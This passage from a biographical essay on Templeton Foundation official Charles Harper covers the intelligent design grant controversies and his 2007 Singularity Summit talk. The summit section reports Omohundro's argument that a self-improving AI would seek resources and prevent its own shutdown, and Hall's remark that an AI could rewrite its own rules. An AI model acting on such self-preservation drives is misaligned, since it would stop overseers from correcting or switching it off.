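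Dembski won one of the seven grants, for a book called *Being as Communion*. At his request, the money went to the Discovery Institute rather than to Baylor University, which had just hired him. His proposal began with what he called complex specified information, roughly a pattern that is both very improbable and recognizably meaningful. He proposed a law that undirected natural causes can pass on such information but never create it. From this he inferred that nature has an underlying purpose, and he planned to use that idea as the basis for a metaphysics in which to exist is to exchange information.

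Grassie recalled that the judges doubted whether anyone could formulate such a law and were uneasy about the intelligent design movement. They liked the metaphysics and theology, but the metaphysics rested on the law. The law would mean that evolution cannot account for the information in living things, a claim central to intelligent design. The judges paid for a book that took this claim as a premise, though they may not have meant to support intelligent design.

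In 2002 Dembski published a different book, *No Free Lunch*, and asked for a second installment. Grassie told him that this book was not the work of metaphysics and theology he had promised. When Grassie wrote his account, Dembski still had not produced the promised book, though three of the other six winners had not finished theirs either.

The book appeared as Dembski's *Being as Communion* (2014), fifteen years after the award. By then the proposed law had become a claim about searches. Dembski argued that if a method finds a target more easily than blind chance would, something must first have found that method, and the difficulty of finding it cancels the gain. In *New arguments for 'intelligent design'?*, Gagnon (2015) objected that Dembski kept switching between two meanings of information, one that measures how improbable a pattern is and another that concerns how well organized it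 is. He also found the metaphysics, the part the judges had liked, "meagre" compared with what Dembski had announced.

### What the grant does and does not settle

Dembski's 1999 book grant does not contradict Harper's remark that research proposals never came in. Harper was describing a request for scientific research on intelligent design, and Dembski had applied to a separate, general competition for books on science and religion.

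The grant counts more heavily against the claim that recipients turned to intelligent design only afterward. A reader of Meert's blog soon noticed that Dembski had published *The Design Inference*, the book that made his name in the movement, in 1998, a year before the award. According to Grassie, the judges already had concerns about the movement when they chose him. The claim may well be right about others, and Harper's four recipients may not have included Dembski, but it doesn't work as a general defense. Goodstein's description of the early grants as funding for conferences and courses also left out the book grant and the money for Gonzalez.

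Grassie conceded that there had "certainly" been sympathy for parts of the intelligent design argument in the early years, and that the foundation had distanced itself slowly, "perhaps too slowly". Elsberry, a firm opponent of intelligent design, went further in *Templeton Foundation Says*. He thought the movement had deceived the foundation and that the foundation should have the courage to admit it.

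Grassie said the break came because his institute had tired of a political campaign to change public education, whose core, he thought, was mostly people who think the Earth is young. In 2000 he had privately urged Dembski to dissociate himself from them, and Dembski had publicly refused. In his 2007 reply, which He Lives quoted in *Playing the Hero* (2007), Dembski accused Grassie and Harper of an "obsessive need" to approve only "the right sorts of people". This was in effect a charge of blacklisting, which Harper had said the foundation would not do. Nothing in the exchange shows Harper making such a demand, and Grassie said he could not speak for the foundation.

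The foundation's policy did harden, though. In November 2006 it stopped describing its work as "science and religion", a phrase that Thompson said the intelligent design movement had "hijacked". By 2011 the foundation was telling intelligent design researchers on its website not to apply, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Nature on Templeton* (2011). This departs from Harper's principle of letting expert panels judge each proposal on its merits, although a foundation can reasonably decline to fund a subject it considers unsound.

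### Does the money blur science and religion?

Other critics were less concerned with intelligent design. John Horgan, a science writer and agnostic, accepted $15,000 from the foundation for a journalism fellowship at Cambridge in the summer of 2005. He explained why he felt guilty about it in *The Templeton Foundation* (April 2006). Of the speakers he heard, only the biologist Richard Dawkins attacked religion. The others were three agnostics, a Jew, a deist and twelve Christians. When Horgan told a foundation official over dinner that he hoped humanity would outgrow religion, she said she didn't think someone with those opinions should have accepted a fellowship.

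Horgan worried most that people who take the foundation's money censor themselves. At a foundation-sponsored conference at Stanford in 2003, several nonreligious scientists told him privately that they had not challenged the religious speakers for fear of offending them and their hosts. He also thought the foundation was closer to intelligent design than its rejection of the idea suggested. Several Cambridge speakers ridiculed intelligent design, but Polkinghorne and the cosmologist John Barrow, Harper's co-editor, argued that the laws of physics look fine-tuned for human life, which Horgan called "the physics version of intelligent design".

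The comparison is partly fair, since both arguments can lead from features of nature to a designer. But intelligent design requires biologists to be wrong about evolution, while the fine-tuning argument relies on accepted physics, and the dispute is only over what that physics means. The evidence of self-censorship is also thin. It consists of a few private conversations, and Horgan himself criticized the foundation in print after earning $23,800 from the fellowship and three articles for Templeton publications. However, people who keep quiet leave little evidence of doing so.

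He suggested that the foundation declare itself open to the conclusion that science and religion are incompatible, and that it give the Templeton Prize to an opponent of religion such as Dawkins or the physicist Steven Weinberg.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, had already criticized the foundation for blurring the line between science and religion, though in November 2005 he acknowledged that it was at least not promoting intelligent design. In a post also titled *The Templeton Foundation*, Woit (2006) was more concerned with how much the foundation was spending. It spent about $60 million a year, roughly the National Science Foundation's whole budget for theoretical physics, and planned to double that. He thought this much money could draw scientists into work they would otherwise have ignored, and that their names gave the foundation prestige whatever they wrote. A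 new program for foundational questions in physics, with $2 million to award, had received 172 proposals, many from leading universities, requesting a total of $23 million.

The comparison of budgets overstates the foundation's weight in physics, because its $60 million was spread over more than 300 projects, some on subjects as far from physics as forgiveness. Anthony Aguirre, one of the program's directors, also told Woit's readers that the program was independent and had received only its seed money from the foundation. Woit worried most about money for meetings on string theory and the multiverse, the idea that ours is one of many universes, which he considered pseudoscience. His complaint was more about bad physics than about religion. Many physicists see the multiverse as the main alternative to a designer in explaining fine-tuning, so a foundation trying to buy religious conclusions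 would have had little reason to fund meetings on it.

### Harper at Beyond Belief

Harper does not seem to have answered Horgan or Woit directly. But he faced similar criticism in person in November 2006, at the Beyond Belief conference at the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California. The investor who paid for the conference accepted being described as a kind of "anti-Templeton". The program in Edge's *Beyond Belief* (2006) lists Harper in a session on the second day with the anthropologist Scott Atran, the writer Ann Druyan and Sir Harold Kroto, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Kroto suggested, as Horgan had, that the next Templeton Prize should go to Dawkins.

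*A Free-for-All on Science and Religion* (Johnson, 2006) describes Harper's response to two days of talks in which speakers accused the foundation of blurring the line between science and faith. He denounced "pop conflict books" such as Dawkins's *The God Delusion* as "commercialized ideological scientism", meaning that they sold the philosophy that only science can reach the truth. Richard Sloan, a professor of behavioral medicine at Columbia, replied angrily that he had written his own book to counter "garbage research" the foundation had financed, such as research on the healing effects of prayer.

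Harper had a point about scientism, because the claim that science has a monopoly on truth is itself philosophical. Dawkins's approach also drew criticism from the anthropologist Melvin Konner, who said he had "not a flicker" of faith and called it simplistic and uninformed. Harper's jab about profit was weaker, because he was an officer of a foundation that paid writers and speakers so well. Sloan's complaint had less force against the large trial of prayer published earlier that year, which was carefully designed and found no benefit. But Harper, at least in Johnson's report, attacked the critics' books and did not address whether the foundation's money was changing what scientists studied or said.

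Later inquiries found little evidence that the foundation pressured the people it paid. The journalist Nathan Schneider investigated in 2010 and found nothing to contradict nonreligious scientists who said their grants came without conditions, according to Philanthropy Daily. The physicist Sean Carroll, who refuses the foundation's money, wrote on his blog Preposterous Universe in 2013 that there was "little hard evidence" of such influence, and named Horgan's essay as perhaps the most explicit example. Carroll objected to the foundation's purpose, regardless of whether it influenced grantees. When he turned down a $2,000 honorarium in 2005, he explained that the foundation's whole purpose was to make science and religion look like parts of one undertaking, and that he did not want to lend his name to it.

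## The 2007 talk on superintelligence and work after the foundation

Ten months after Beyond Belief, Harper spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on artificial intelligence held at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on September 8 and 9, 2007. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change accelerates. The organizer was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

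### The summit

In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, the institute's director, Emerson (2007), announced 17 speakers and set the ticket price at $50 to attract a large audience. Bailey (2007) reported in the magazine *Reason* that about 600 people came (*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*). Omohundro (2007), one of the speakers, put the number at about 1,000 in *The Singularity Summit 2007*.

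Most of the speakers built AI systems, invested in technology or forecast its future. They included MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The inventor Ray Kurzweil joined by video. Harper, then the foundation's senior vice president, was the only announced speaker from a grant-making foundation. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel hosted the event and opened it by predicting that the 21st century would be far greater or far more terrible than the 20th, according to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007).

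Yudkowsky explained that people meant different things by the Singularity. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge meant a point past which nobody can foresee events, because people cannot predict what minds much smarter than their own will do. Kurzweil meant the result of steadily accelerating progress in information technology, with people merging with their machines along the way. The mathematician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smart enough to improve its own design gets better at improving it with each round, until it becomes a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's.

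To show how strange this could be, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that worked like a human one but a million times faster. It would do a year's worth of thinking every 31 seconds, and two million years' worth in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law. The case is extreme, but it shows why someone who worried about how slowly societies adapt might be invited to speak at a conference about computers.

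### The dilemma of power

Harper called his talk "Superintelligence, the 'Dilemma of Power,' and the transformation of desire". MIRI, the organizer, has a recording and a transcript in its list of talks, *Singularity Summit*. This account relies on Bailey, who quoted a single sentence from the talk.

In that sentence Harper argued that science and technology create new forms of power, but that cultures "do not easily create parallel capacities of stewardship". By stewardship he meant the ability to use a new power for good and to restrain people from using it for harm. A society can therefore have a power for some time before it knows how to handle it. Superintelligence would presumably be the hardest case, since it could invent further powers by itself.

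The word "dilemma" suggests a choice between two bad options. A society can give up a dangerous technology and lose its benefits, or accept it and risk its misuse. Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had chosen the first option, calling on people to stop trying to build machines of this kind. Bailey mentioned the two men together, but Harper's sentence doesn't go as far as Joy's position, because wanting societies to get better at using new powers well is different from asking them to give those powers up.

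An exchange on the first morning illustrates the gap Harper had in mind. Brooks told the audience that the American military had 5,000 robots in Iraq, up from none in 2001. Someone asked whether it was a good idea to give AI to the military. Brooks replied that scientists must think about control mechanisms and build them, but that the question lay outside AI. This division of labor is reasonable if somebody else is working on the question, but Harper worried that often nobody was, or at least nobody who could keep up.

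The gap is more serious if there is less time to close it, and the speakers disagreed about how much time there was. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five, which turned out to be much too soon. Kurzweil expected it before 2030. The sociologist James Hughes allowed more time. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), he considered self-willed machine minds smarter than people "very likely" within fifty years.

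Harper's sentence also describes only powers that people use, for good or ill, and leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence might act on its own. Stephen Omohundro argued at the summit that a self-improving AI would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks and would develop four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. A machine is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to gather resources and prevent shutdown. That could bring it into competition with people even if nobody had bad intentions, so restraining malevolent users would not solve the problem.

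### The transformation of desire

Bailey did not mention the last part of Harper's title, "the transformation of desire," or report any proposal from him. Harper more likely meant the desires of people than those of machines, since he located the shortage of stewardship in cultures and civilizations. Changing machines' desires was roughly what Omohundro had in mind when he suggested teaching AIs the highest human values, such as love and compassion. Harper may have thought that laws and inspectors can do only so much about people who badly want to misuse a power, and that what people want has to change as well. That would fit the foundation's interests, since it was paying for research on spiritual transformation and unlimited love. This interpretation is a guess based on a title and one sentence.

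If Harper did mean this, the problem is that a change of heart can make a society much kinder on average and still miss a few people. The world had about 6.7 billion people in 2007, and a change that reached all but one in a million of them would have left 6,700 unchanged. Those few matter a lot if a handful of people with the right software can do great harm without an army. Bailey similarly doubted that anyone could permanently stop psychopathic individuals or groups from building AIs in secret.

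Another question is which desires are the right ones. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine the values the ancient Greeks might have given their AIs. Those AIs would surely have blocked a civilization that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. The same worry applies less strongly to reforming people, because they can change their minds later, whereas a powerful machine might not let them.

Other speakers had more specific suggestions. Voss imagined everyone having a very smart AI assistant to guide them toward good moral choices, which would change how people act, if not what they want. Bailey wondered whether anyone could ignore the "suggestions" of an assistant that much smarter than its owner. Hughes raised the possibility of letting only governments own the most dangerous AIs, as with nuclear weapons.

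J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, argued against giving AIs fixed moral rules. He asked how the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws from nearly four thousand years ago that covered fraud by herdsmen, would have dealt with the Enron scandal. He added that a very smart AI could rewrite any rule in its own code. Hall therefore wanted developers to give AIs something like a conscience, which can apply old principles to new situations, and to publish the code so that outsiders could inspect it.

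Hall borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's observation that people already live with "superhuman psychopaths", namely corporations, and are not all dead, partly because corporations have to let outsiders audit their books. The comparison is perhaps the best reply to Harper that anyone made at the summit, although Hall does not seem to have intended it as one. Auditing is a capacity for stewardship that societies invented to deal with a new kind of power, and it works tolerably well. But auditors can understand a company's books, and they have had many companies to practice on. With the first superintelligence, they might have neither advantage, even if its code were public.

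Harper had a chance to discuss this with Hall on a panel they shared with Thiel, who had spoken about financial markets. MIRI lists a recording of the panel but no transcript, and Bailey did not report on it.

### Bailey's objection

Bailey thought Harper was wrong. He wrote that modern history "strongly suggests" the opposite, because more people than ever were wealthy, educated and free. Violence per person had been falling too, despite the terrible toll of the 20th century. He reasoned that if technical power had kept growing while life kept getting better, people must have been doing "something more right than wrong".

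This is a good answer to the broad version of Harper's claim. If societies usually failed to manage new powers, a century full of them should have left most people worse off, but most people ended up better off. Harper can reply that he said only that stewardship does not come *easily*. Societies might make some harmful mistakes with each new technology before learning to handle it, and life could still improve. But that makes his claim much less alarming, and also hard to test, since almost any history would fit it.

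One might also doubt how fast life was improving. Norvig told the summit that world output had grown at a steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil answered that such figures leave out how much better products have become. His example was the Apple II, which cost $2,275 with 48 kilobytes of memory in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new and vastly more capable iMac cost $1,149. Kurzweil had a point about the statistics, but his example shows the growth of computing power, which Harper never disputed. Bailey needed evidence that people were using that power well, and even the steady growth Norvig described is some evidence of that.

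The objection is much weaker against the narrower worry that a new power might cause a rare but enormous disaster. Suppose that each year after 1945 had a 1% chance of a nuclear war that destroyed civilization. The chance of reaching 2007 without one would have been 0.99^62, or about 54%. So even in a world that dangerous, people would more likely than not have seen what Bailey saw, with incomes and education rising the whole time. But if the risk stayed the same for another 200 years, the chance of such a war in that time would be about 87%.

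Given the good record, the risk was probably below 5% a year, because a risk that high would have left only about a 4% chance of getting through those 62 years. (Even this inference is a little shaky, because if such a war had happened, there might have been nobody left to consult the record.) But we can't tell from the record whether the risk was 1% a year or a hundredth of that, and the difference is enormous over a few centuries. For superintelligence there was no record in 2007, because nobody had built it.

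None of this shows that Harper was right. Any period without a disaster is consistent with some small risk of one, so the possibility of disaster proves very little. He also needed a reason to think the risk from superintelligence was large, and a general remark about cultures falling behind their inventions isn't one. Omohundro's argument about drives comes closer because it describes a specific way things could go wrong, though it assumes the machine would pursue its goals relentlessly.

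Bailey's figures on violence can support either man. He wrote that 262 million people died of violence in the 20th century, and that governments killed most of them with "pretty crude technologies". This helps Bailey because it means advanced technology was not the main cause. But people usually rely on governments to restrain dangerous powers. If governments killed that many people with crude tools, it is reasonable to worry about what they would do with better ones.

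Bailey seems to have taken this point seriously. He immediately added that it was reasonable to ask whether self-willed AIs were too dangerous to release. He rejected a government monopoly on them, since he counted governments among the superhuman psychopaths, and concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute would build a friendly AI first. He was hoping, in effect, that somebody would develop the missing stewardship in time, so on AI, at least, he and Harper were closer than "wrong" suggests.

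### After the foundation

Harper was still senior vice president at the time of the summit, so he left the foundation some time after September 2007. Closer To Truth now describes him as a "Philanthropic Consultant, Philosopher of Science, and Theologian". Its profile gives no date or reason for his departure and names none of his clients. Three of the essay collections he helped edit came out in 2010 and 2011, but such books take years to prepare, so their publication dates don't show whether he was still at the foundation then.
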